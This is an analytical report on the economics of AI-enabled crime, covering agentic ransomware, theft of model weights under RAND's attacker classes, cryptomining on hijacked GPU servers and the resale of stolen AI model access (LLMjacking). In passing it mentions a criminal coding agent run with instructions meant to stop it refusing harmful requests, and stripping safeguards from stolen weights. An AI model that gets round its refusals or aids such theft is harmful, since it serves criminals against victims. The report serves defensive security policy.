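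The attack may also have been a poor way to make money. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, pointed out that the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom and had encrypted the data in a way that made recovery impossible. If the address was invented, the criminal would not have received any ransom a victim paid. If word spreads that the data can't be recovered, later victims have no reason to pay. Carlini and colleagues treat a model's mistakes as a small percentage off the income, which is reasonable when the model is looking for flaws. But if an agent repeats a mistake in the payment details, the criminal loses all the income.

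*JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, by the security company ZeroFox, says that agents are very likely to change the work of ransomware affiliates within six to twelve months. Lyne and MacColl expect little adoption while existing methods remain profitable. The forecasts are easier to reconcile if affiliates adopt agents to do the same extortion with less labour.

### Sorting stolen data

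Both camps agree that AI helps criminals find the useful parts of what they have stolen. The Enron tests were mostly about this, and FulcrumSec has already used AI this way to pressure a victim. CyberInsider reports that Google's analysts also found a criminal dashboard called Recon that had organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys.

Sorting stolen data costs little compared with what it might bring in. The blackmail search of 150 people's mail cost several thousand dollars at 2025 prices. It would pay for itself if it raised the $150,000 median ransom among Coveware's clients by a few per cent. The gang already has the data, and the victim is the one who pays, so better sorting raises takings without another break-in or a new way to cash out.

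This matters most to organisations whose secrets outsiders find hard to value. Any thief understands a list of credit card numbers, but few could pick out which of a laboratory's files it would pay to keep private. According to SiliconANGLE, Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, worked on a 2026 case in which thieves took drug research and a private AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both. AI developers hold many secrets of this sort, including training methods, unpublished results and source code. A language model could search all of this for passages in which employees say what would hurt the company if it got out.

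AI would be less reliable at estimating what a technical secret is worth. Anyone who read about the affair in the Enron emails could see that it was damaging, but the value of a training method depends on what rivals already know, and the stolen files may not show that. A gang could still make a large demand and see how the company reacts.

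## The view that weights will be stolen because rich buyers want them

On this view, demand from governments and rival AI companies will draw criminals to model weights. Some of these buyers could pay far more than most ransomware victims, and they know what a frontier model would be worth to them, so a criminal wouldn't have to judge its value. Criminals could steal weights first and find a customer later, take a contract from a state, or bribe an employee who already has access.

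*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes weights as potentially worth billions of dollars. If a thief got only 1% of $1 billion, that would be $10 million, about five times the average ransom that Coveware's paying clients paid in the second quarter of 2026. The targeted break-in in the earlier example cost $150,000, had a 5% chance of success and lost money when the weights sold for $2 million. At $10 million it would pay:

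0.05 × $10,000,000 − $150,000 = $350,000 profit

This view assumes that criminals can steal frontier weights, and that someone would rather buy from them than get the same abilities another way.

### RAND's classes of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) examined who could steal weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including senior staff at frontier AI companies and government security specialists, and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them.

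| Class | People | Time | Budget (up to) | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; also insiders |
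| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few highest priorities |

Cybercrime syndicates are in the third class and start with their own attack infrastructure but no access to the target. RAND puts insiders in the same class because stopping them costs about as much. Insiders have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but some, such as senior researchers, may already have permission to work with the weights.

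The $1 million is an upper limit rather than a typical cost. A gang that spent all of it for a 5% chance of success would need a buyer to pay $20 million to break even, or $4 million if the chance were 25%.

RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The experts agreed more about the first three classes than about states, and generally saw insiders as a significant risk. Each score is for a single operation, so the chance that at least one gang succeeds is higher if many try.

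For each class RAND then described a level of security that would probably stop it. Level 2 consists mostly of good ordinary practice, such as encryption, strong authentication and regular outside testing. It does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Level 3 aims to stop syndicates and insiders. It requires a developer to:

- keep the weights in central storage on dedicated machines, and cut the number of people who can reach them
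- let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult
- run a programme to detect insider threats, and set decoys for intruders
- hire an elite outside team to attack the system, with access to its design and code
- maintain two independent layers of security, on the assumption that an attacker will get through one.

The size of the weights also helps the defender, because copying out terabytes is easier to notice than copying a list of passwords.

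A training method can be much smaller than a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 work, applies the same five classes to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, some of which a person could pass on in a conversation. The experts consulted for it ranked human intelligence, such as bribery or getting staff to talk, as the most important threat. Weights give a thief a working model at once, while a method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without those could sell the method to someone who has them. That thief's role would be close to the supplier's in this view, but they describe such a sale as a possibility, not as something that has happened.

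### What companies have promised

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which the company's security should stop hacktivists, criminal groups, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This list roughly matches RAND's first three classes of attacker. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later that would also keep out states. The paper criticised the company for being vague about how much it would spend on security. Three newer versions of the policy took effect between late April and July 2026, and Anthropic has worked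 under version 3.4 since 8 July.

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's Level 2 security for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that attackers with few resources would gain most from such a model but were unlikely to be able to steal it. A criminal market in weights would weaken that argument, because someone who can't steal a model might still be able to buy one.

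In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its recommended security level in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the security standard for misuse is now "Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors to RAND's Level 2. Google therefore treats employees and rich criminal groups as people who might plausibly steal weights, though the standard is still below Level 3. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that the company was still assessing new models against the framework in October.

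The framework also lets Google fall short of the recommended level. Google may judge its security adequate if, for example, it matches what other developers apply to similar models, which could be a low standard if those developers are careless. A thief who wants money also has no reason to attack the best-defended company when another has a model nearly as good.

Security varies a great deal between companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. It also warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

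### No confirmed theft by the end of 2025

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts one leak, and arguably two, of a leading model of its time. One was a Meta language model in 2023 and the other was a model from the French company Mistral, reported in January 2024. Criminals have little to gain from selling a leaked model, since anyone can get it for free. The thieves in Mandiant's 2026 healthcare case took a private model, but not from a frontier developer.

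The lack of known thefts is stronger evidence against open sales of stolen weights than against private ones. A gang that advertised weights to many buyers would probably attract attention, but a private sale to an intelligence agency might never come to light. National security experts told RAND that the great majority of operations they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

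### Distillation and the demand for American models

The best evidence that rich buyers exist is a September 2026 advisory from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and so developed their own models faster and more cheaply. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

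These are accusations, and one set of dates looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 had appeared early that year. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3. American developers had made similar accusations before. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

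If the accusations are right, well-funded companies want American models' abilities enough to break the developers' terms and disguise where their requests come from. NSA, CISA and FBI say they do this partly through transfer stations, grey-market services that resell access to AI models through pooled accounts or keys, some of them stolen. Illicit dealers are thus already meeting rich companies' demand for AI, but they sell access rather than weights.

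Distillation also lets these companies get much of what they want without a break-in. Even at $1 each, which is probably far too high, the 16 million exchanges would cost $16 million, while Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions. A company would still have to pay to train its own model on the answers, but it could repeat the process with each new American release, whereas stolen weights are a copy of one model that soon falls behind. A buyer with that option has little reason to pay hundreds of millions for weights, though it might still pay the $10 million in the example.

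Some buyers would want more than distillation can provide. Distillation produces an imitation that may be weaker than the original, and it doesn't work on a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Someone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards and use it without the developer watching. An intelligence agency may care about that more than a company that wants a good chatbot would.

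Distillation could also become harder. The three agencies advise American developers to share intelligence about suspicious accounts and, when they suspect distillation, to alter answers subtly to make the copied data worth less. If that works, demand for weights should rise. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that an earlier American plan would worry Chinese laboratories, and describes distillation as a cheap way to improve weaker models.

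### Criminals who sell to states

States buy stolen information from hackers. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking for China's security ministries. Prosecutors said i-Soon sometimes broke in at the ministries' request and sometimes on its own initiative, then tried to sell them what it had taken. Its price was allegedly about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox.

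The i-Soon case is fairly firm evidence that a state will pay for goods it didn't order. It is weaker evidence about ransomware gangs, because i-Soon was a registered company with regular government customers, while a foreign ministry buying weights from a gang would have to trust a stranger. The prices were also low. Even $75,000 is less than a tenth of the $1 million that RAND's third class can spend on an operation.

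The states best able to pay for stolen weights are often also the best able to steal them. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the fourth of its five classes. It cites an estimate that North Korea puts $400 million to $800 million into cyber operations, and a statement by an FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Such states also reuse tools they have already paid for, so each further operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

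A state might still hire or buy from criminals so it could deny involvement, or because a gang had already got into a developer's network by chance. The most likely buyer of stolen weights may be a government with money and hardware but few good hackers of its own.

### Insiders

A gang can get past its hardest technical problem by recruiting an employee with access to the weights. TrendAI's *What cybercriminals look for in corporate insiders* describes a market in which brokers offer employees fixed payments, a share of the profits and bonuses for recruiting colleagues. TrendAI expects criminals to try to recruit more people from AI companies as those companies accumulate weights and data, but it sells security and so has a commercial interest in that forecast. The Medusa gang tried to recruit a BBC employee, but it wanted to extort the BBC and had no outside buyer.

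Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. As Axios describes the case, the engineer dealt with the companies directly, so a criminal middleman had nothing to earn.

Bribing someone in that position could be expensive. Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and would face a 30% chance of ten years in prison. By Becker's method, the expected loss of earnings is 0.3 × 10 × $500,000 = $1.5 million, before adding anything for lost freedom. An engineer who is indifferent to risk would refuse any smaller bribe. The gang could therefore keep at most $500,000 if the weights sold for $2 million, and at most $8.5 million if they sold for $10 million.

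An employee with a grudge might help for little money, and one a gang was blackmailing might help for none. A state can also get its own agent hired instead of paying a gang, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that ordinary background checks may not detect such an agent. An agent who plans to leave the country right after the theft has less reason to fear prison.

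## What hijacked AI servers earn

A thief who controls someone else's GPU server can earn money straight away by mining cryptocurrency, while a thief who has stolen weights needs a buyer. The server thief could also rent the server out or run AI models on it. If Lyne and MacColl are right, most thieves will mine even if the other uses are worth more, because cryptojackers already know how to do it.

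### How mining pays

In a proof-of-work cryptocurrency, computers called miners compete to add each new batch of payments to a shared ledger by guessing the answer to a puzzle. The first to find it earns newly issued coins. A single server would hardly ever win, so criminals join a mining pool, which combines many miners' guesses and splits each reward by the work each one did. The pool pays the coins into the criminal's wallet, an account that anyone with its secret key can spend from.

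A machine's daily income is roughly

income = (h ÷ H) × B × P

where h is the number of guesses the machine makes per second, H is the number all miners make, B is the number of coins issued per day and P is the price of a coin. The currency's rules largely fix B, so each machine earns less as others join. A cryptojacker's victim pays for the hardware and the electricity, so almost all of this income is profit.

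Criminals mostly mine Monero. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) explains that ordinary computers can no longer earn much from Bitcoin because specialised chips took over its mining. Monero's puzzle needs memory as well as processing power, which makes such chips inefficient, and its developers change the puzzle from time to time to discourage new chip designs. Monero also hides who pays whom, so investigators find the coins hard to follow once they leave the mining pool.

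GPUs are poor at Monero's puzzle, and until September 2022 their owners mostly mined Ethereum instead. That month Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, in which people who lock up coins as a deposit add the new batches, so it no longer needed miners. According to CoinCalculators' *RTX 4090 Mining Calculator*, GPU miners lost their largest market overnight. They were left with smaller coins, such as Ergo and Ravencoin, for which B × P is much lower.

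In May 2026, MiningBoard's page *Nvidia H100 NVL* estimated that mining Ergo on one of these data-centre GPUs would earn 53 cents a day and use 96 cents of electricity. An owner would lose money, but a thief who doesn't pay for the electricity would keep the 53 cents.

Mining earnings can jump when a new coin appears. NewMaxx (2026), in *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush*, reported that an RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, could earn $17.19 a day from a coin called Pearl at the end of May, half of what it had earned in April. Earnings from established coins also vary a lot. MiningBoard's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090* gave an estimate in May 2026 of $3.10 a day for mining on the RTX 4090, the 5090's predecessor. A later MiningBoard estimate was 80 cents.

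### What mining malware has earned

Some mining pools publish what they pay to each wallet, and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used those records to estimate criminals' income. They collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to early 2019, found that 1.2 million were connected with mining, and extracted the wallet addresses. They grouped samples that shared wallets, servers or other infrastructure into campaigns. The 2,235 Monero campaigns whose income they could measure had mined about 741,000 coins, worth $58 million at the exchange rates on the days the pools paid. Altogether, criminals had mined more than 4% of the Monero in circulation.

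The top ten campaigns earned more than the other 2,225 combined, and one of them mined 22% of the coins, worth about $20 million. According to the paper's table, 2,013 of the 2,235 campaigns (90%) mined fewer than 100 coins, although its text gives the share as 99%. At the average price implied by the totals, 100 coins were worth about $7,800. Coveware's clients paid a median ransom of about 19 times that amount in the second quarter of 2026.

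The dollar amounts also depended on Monero's price when the mining pools paid out. One of the top ten campaigns mined 22,520 coins worth $5 million, while another mined 20,694 coins worth $38,000 because it received most of them when Monero was cheap. The researchers couldn't tell when anyone sold, and a criminal who held on to the second campaign's coins could have made far more.

Mining Monero on hijacked machines cost little to start. Criminal forums sold mining software disguised to get past antivirus programs for $35 on average, and some sellers took 2% of the proceeds instead. Expanding was harder because mining pools ban wallets that seem to belong to a network of hijacked machines. Forum users advised keeping to fewer than 2,000 machines or hiding them behind an intermediary server. Of the 15 campaigns that mined more than 10,000 coins, about a quarter used alternative web addresses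 to disguise their connections to a pool, compared with 1.1% of all campaigns.

The best-known estimate of what victims lose dates from 2022, when Sysdig calculated that criminals would run up $430,000 in cloud bills to mine $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency, or $53 for every dollar earned. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) explains the method. Sysdig's researchers found ten wallets belonging to TeamTNT, a group that was probably one person, and traced about 40 Monero coins to them. They then mined on various rented Amazon servers and found that one coin typically cost about $11,000 in rent. The $430,000 is therefore an estimate of what victims would have paid at Amazon's prices. The calculation uses Monero's price from around April 2022 and servers without GPUs.

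One TeamTNT campaign allegedly compromised more than 10,000 machines. If the $8,100 was all the group made, it earned at most about 80 cents from each, though Lang thinks there were probably other wallets. The hypothetical scan earlier assumed $50 from each open host. At 80 cents each, its 1,000 open hosts would bring in $800, less than the $1,000 cost of the scan. Attackers would then need either very cheap scanning or better machines, which AI servers often are.

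### The attacks on Ray

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines. Its control panel accepts jobs without a password, because the maintainers expect users to keep it on a private network. Many users leave it open to the internet, where anyone who finds it can submit a job. Public databases of software flaws list the missing password as a vulnerability, but the maintainers consider it part of the design and have not changed it.

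Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe two waves of attacks on Ray servers seen by their employer, the security company Oligo. In March 2024 Oligo reported that criminals had compromised thousands of these servers, some as early as late 2023, to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. In November 2025 it found a new group calling itself IronErn440, possibly active since September 2024. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The 230,000 included decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

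IronErn440 used about 60% of the processors and GPUs it found. On one cluster of more than a thousand machines, 60% ran at full load and the rest stayed free, so the owner's work would have slowed down without stopping. Taking 60% pays better than taking everything if it lets the miner run at least 1.67 times as long (1 ÷ 0.6). Akamai describes a Monero miner that similarly limits itself to half of the processor's capacity on servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine.

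Several gangs targeted the same Ray servers. IronErn440's scripts shut down rival miners and blocked the servers' connections to rival mining pools, but left the group's own miner running. Two miners sharing a server would each get about half the income, so removing a rival roughly doubles a gang's income from that server at almost no cost.

The group also stole passwords, including one that gave full control of a company's live database. On some machines it could have reached private models, and one server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Wiz, another security company, says the group took models and datasets, but Lumelsky and Elbaz write only that it could have stolen the models. If it didn't take them, that would fit Lyne and MacColl's view, though a small company's model might have been hard to sell anyway.

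Oligo published no figure for what the group earned. IronErn440 ranked first among more than 100 miners in its new mining pool, but that may not be worth much in a pool so small. Renting the cluster of more than a thousand machines would cost over $3 million a year, so 60% of it would cost about $1.8 million. At Sysdig's ratio of $53 in compute costs to $1 mined, using that share for a whole year would earn about $34,000, or $93 a day, though few clusters that size would go a year without anyone noticing. Monero's price has changed since 2022, so the real figure could easily be twice that or half.

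### Mining on other AI servers

Criminals were still mining cryptocurrency on Ray servers in late October 2026. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an attack in which the intruders listed the victim's GPUs, then installed separate miners for the CPU and the GPUs. They also altered the monitoring software to report the GPUs as idle, with fake temperature and power readings.

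PoeLLM is the largest recent campaign with a known number of victims. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that most victims appeared to be running outdated AI software, such as Ollama or LiteLLM, a gateway that stores keys for model providers and passes requests to them. The miners sent their work to Kryptex, a Russian mining service.

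One of the few dollar figures comes from Sysdig's *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload*, which describes a 2025 attack that mined Monero and a second coin suited to GPUs. The first wallet the researchers found contained only about $700.

Attackers often combine mining with other activities. Microsoft (2026) studied three kinds of compromised AI server and found that attackers on LiteLLM collected keys and database contents and also installed a miner. Copying keys doesn't slow the miner, so the thief can earn from both until the owner notices the mining and cancels the keys. A thief who expected to earn a lot from the keys would therefore do better not to install a miner.

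Some thieves seem to take the mining income and ignore what else the server offers. In a case that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July, the security company Darktrace saw an AI gateway download what appeared to be a standard Monero miner and then connect repeatedly to a mining pool. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* adds that the server had permission to use the AI models Amazon sells, which could have been worth more than its processor. Darktrace found signs of an ordinary password-guessing attack. The attacker may never have learned that the machine was an AI gateway.

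### Eight GPUs for ten days

Suppose a criminal spends ten days in control of eight Nvidia H100s, which are data-centre GPUs made for AI. That gives the criminal 8 × 24 × 10 = 1,920 GPU-hours.

Kryptex's *NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3* puts the profit from mining on an H100 at $706 over the previous year, or $1.93 a day after electricity, assuming the owner always mined the best-paying coin. MiningBoard's *Nvidia H100* puts the electricity at 84 cents a day, which a thief doesn't pay, so a thief would earn about $2.77 a day. MiningBoard also estimates that an owner who rents an H100 to AI users receives $23.81 a day. Lumelsky and Elbaz quote $3 to $4 an hour to rent an A100 from a cloud company. The A100 is older and slower than the H100, so a victim renting an H100 probably pays more.

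| Measure | One GPU for a day | Eight GPUs for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Thief's income from mining | $2.77 | about $222 |
| Owner's income from renting them out | $23.81 | about $1,905 |
| Victim's cloud bill | $72 to $96 | $5,760 to $7,680 |

The victim pays $26 to $35 for each dollar mined. Sysdig's ratio was higher, but it was based on different hardware and 2022 prices. The gap is usually large because anyone with a suitable chip can mine, so people keep joining until mining earns little more than the cost of the electricity. A cloud bill also covers the chip, the building, the staff and the cloud company's profit.

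Mining income depends a good deal on the chip and the coin. Kryptex's *NVIDIA A100* gives a yearly profit of $275 for the A100, so eight of them would earn about $60 in ten days after electricity. The H100 NVL, a version of the H100, would earn $42 from mining Ergo and about $3,500 from rental at MiningBoard's average rate. Eight RTX 5090s mining Pearl at its late May 2026 price would have made $1,375, close to the rental income from eight H100s. To earn that much, though, a thief would need to control suitable cards during the few weeks when mining pays that well.

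Renting the H100s out would bring in more than eight times as much as mining, so a thief with better than a 12% chance of getting paid would earn more on average by renting. However, no such rentals appear in the reports on the Ray and LiteLLM attacks, and a thief might not bother for practical reasons. A rental marketplace holds the host's money and can refuse to pay it out. Customers want machines that stay online and run at full speed, which makes the theft harder to hide from the owner. Mining software can start within minutes, needs no customer and keeps earning until someone removes it.

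This fits Lyne and MacColl's view better than a comparison of prices would suggest. Mining is the least valuable use of the chips, but it is the one that criminals can repeat on thousands of servers without managing each one. Carlini and colleagues' argument about cheaper labour implies that renting would become more practical if AI agents could deal with customers and move customers' work whenever a server disappeared.

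### Creating servers and running models on them

Some thieves start new GPU servers on the victim's cloud account instead of taking over existing ones. In April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, someone used an access key that a company had left exposed to create GPU servers at the company's expense. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that the intruder switched on paid AI services, installed tools for accessing models and tried to raise the account's quota, the cloud company's limit on how many GPUs a customer can use. The intruder could use or resell the AI services, which someone who only wanted to mine cryptocurrency would not have needed.

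A thief who starts new servers in the victim's cloud account costs the victim more than one who mines cryptocurrency on idle GPUs. The cloud company bills the victim full price for every hour the new servers run, and the bill can grow until the account reaches its quota or somebody notices.

Other intruders want the computing power for themselves. Google suspects a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls UNC6508 of running open-weight models in cloud accounts the group had broken into. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* reports that the group spent more than a year stealing data from academic, medical and military research institutions. It sought information on subjects including defence, drones and AI, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that it specifically targeted unpublished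 AI research.

If UNC6508 used eight H100s for ten days, it would have saved about $1,900 at the marketplace rate, or somewhat more if it would otherwise have rented from a large cloud company. That is little money for a government-backed group, and secrecy was probably worth more. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that a model running on the victim's machines sends no requests to an AI company that might be watching for misuse. Research institutions also use a lot of computing power, so one more AI workload may go unnoticed.

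Criminals can get some of the same secrecy without installing anything. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used the lab's decoy model servers to power their own tools between March and May 2026. Two ran automated programs that test systems for weaknesses, and the third used a coding agent with instructions meant to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Servers like these provide free computing power and hide requests from the large AI companies, although the server's owner could read them, as Zenity Labs did.

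A miner earns the same from a GPU whatever its purpose, whereas someone who needs to run a model saves the full price of renting the GPU. As more criminals use AI, some should therefore find hijacked GPUs more useful for running models than for mining. There is still little evidence of this shift, because UNC6508's activity is only suspected and is a spying operation.

### A frontier training cluster

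A cluster for training frontier models has far more GPUs than any of these victims, but mining on it would be a poor reason to break in. Suppose a thief breaks into a cluster of 100,000 H100s and uses 1,000 of them for three days before the staff find out. Mining at $2.77 per GPU per day would earn about $8,300. In the earlier example, AI agents cut the cost of breaking into a developer to $15,000, so the thief would lose money even if the break-in were certain to work. Renting out the GPUs instead could bring in about $71,000, but with a 5% chance of success the expected income would be less than $3,600.

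Earnings would not grow in proportion to the number of GPUs hijacked. If each of 100,000 GPUs still made $2.77 a day, together they would earn $277,000, but mining at that scale would raise H in the formula so much that earnings per GPU would collapse. If a coin pays its miners $20,000 a day in total, a cluster doing 90% of the work would get $18,000, or 18 cents per GPU, and selling that many coins every day would push the coin's price down. Even $2.77 a day for a year would be about $1,000 per GPU, or around 3% of the price of a $30,000 chip.

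The usual ways of hiding a miner would also work badly on a large training cluster. The GPUs in a training run have to wait for one another at each step, so a miner that slows down a few of them slows down the whole run, and engineers watch that speed closely because delays are expensive. A GPU that reports no activity looks normal on a server its owner rarely uses, but on a training cluster it would look like a fault that somebody has to fix. A developer can also put the cluster on a private network with few ways in, although owners do sometimes leave expensive hardware exposed, as happened with the Ray cluster of more than a thousand machines.

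The nearest precedent is a series of break-ins at European supercomputers in 2020. That May, centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland took machines offline after intruders got in with researchers' stolen logins. The security team at EGI, which coordinates computing for European researchers, reported that one group was using academic machines to mine Monero, at some sites only at night. Not every centre said what its intruders were after, and the miners' earnings aren't publicly known.

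Those attacks show that criminals will mine on some of the world's most powerful computers if they can get in easily. Researchers at many universities log in to the same supercomputers, often from machines the centre doesn't control, so a password stolen in one place may work in another. A developer's training cluster has fewer users, most of them employees. The supercomputers also had many ordinary processors, which suit Monero mining, whereas most of a training cluster's value is in its GPUs.

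A criminal who already had access to a training cluster, perhaps through an employee, might still use it to mine cryptocurrency. But the developer would probably pay far more to restart a halted training run than mining could earn.

### Evidence that could settle it

Researchers could measure mining on AI servers the way Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil did for earlier malware, by matching wallets to the payments that pools publish. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* tracked Monero payouts to a single operator, who also made money from advertising fraud. The most useful figure would be the income per GPU server over several months, including coins other than Monero. If it were close to the $2.77 a day in the example, mining would be worthwhile only on many cheaply hijacked servers, but if it were ten times higher, criminals would have little reason to look for another use.

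The best evidence that thieves rent out hijacked GPUs would be a marketplace's records of accounts it closed for offering them, or a seized criminal server with a list of paying customers. Investigators could also look at what thieves do when they find a server with good GPUs. If they keep installing the same miner on every server, as the Darktrace case suggests, Lyne and MacColl are right about this crime. If they start removing miners from the best servers to make room for AI models or paying customers, they are choosing the most valuable use of each machine. That would support Carlini and colleagues, particularly if AI agents were making those choices.

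## The trade in stolen access to AI models

Thieves who rent out a hijacked GPU have to find a customer, which may be one reason they mine cryptocurrency instead. Customers for stolen access to an AI model are easier to find, because many people already use these models and can get the same answers through a stolen account as through a paid one.

Sysdig first reported LLMjacking, and named it, in May 2024. Thieves had stolen cloud credentials and were checking which AI models each credential gave access to. Sysdig calculated that such a theft could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, and later raised its estimate to more than $100,000 by assuming a more expensive model. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) reports that over the next two years, thieves went after new models within days of their release and tried to switch on models for victims who had none enabled. By early 2026, they could sell stolen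 access in a commercial market.

In 2026 companies did receive bills as large as Sysdig's worst cases. Google's incident response team saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals as high as $1 million before victims cut the thieves off, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport.

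### From a leaked key to a bill

Programmers sometimes accidentally publish code that contains the key to their company's AI account, and thieves use automated searches to find these keys. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a group in Google's report that collected company keys from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The group tested each key by asking a model for a single token, which cost almost nothing and didn't set off the victims' security tools.

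Other keys come from phishing, poisoned software packages and infostealers, which are malicious programs that copy passwords and keys from a victim's computer. Thieves also get keys from companies that host AI developers' work. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine such companies that disclosed security incidents in October 2026 and links the attacks to large-scale LLMjacking.

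Thieves can also get into an account without a key or password by stealing a session token, the string that keeps a browser signed in to a website. A copied token also lets them skip the second check that protects many accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a study by Okta, which sells sign-in software. Okta's researchers examined data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which someone had posted on the messaging app Telegram that August. They found thousands of session tokens that still worked for technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. Many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts, so the number that gave access to a paid AI model is unknown.

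A login to a company's whole cloud account is worth more than a key to one model, because the thief can use it to turn on AI services. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never used those services. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) describes a May 2026 campaign in which an intruder filled in the form a cloud company requires before it unlocks its models, then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the traffic slowed. CrowdStrike (2026), the security company that reported the campaign, says the financial damage was large but doesn't give an amount.

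The retailer's key now goes into a pool run by a service that Google Threat Intelligence Group calls an LLM Mixer. The mixer issues its own key to each customer, who uses it to send requests to the mixer. The mixer forwards each request using one of its stolen keys, counts the tokens and hides where the request came from. If the retailer cancels its key, the mixer can switch to another, and the customer may not notice.

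The model's provider charges the retailer list price. Many providers set no default limit on use and bill at the end of a cycle, so the retailer may learn of the theft from an invoice. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, handled cases in which thieves used exposed credentials in a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them. Unit 42 says victims have little chance of getting the money back.

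### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

A single criminal could do all of this, but criminals often divide the work. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a campaign that their employer, Pillar Security, observed between December 2025 and January 2026. Automated scanners searched the internet for AI servers without passwords. Machines linked to the website silver.inc tested the servers they found, typically two to eight hours later. The website sold access to models from more than 30 providers for 40% to 60% less than the official price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

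Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. These were attempted attacks, not sales of stolen access. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to other software. If that share was the same throughout, about 14,000 sessions were related to reselling access. Cohen and Fogel give no figure for silver.inc's customers or income.

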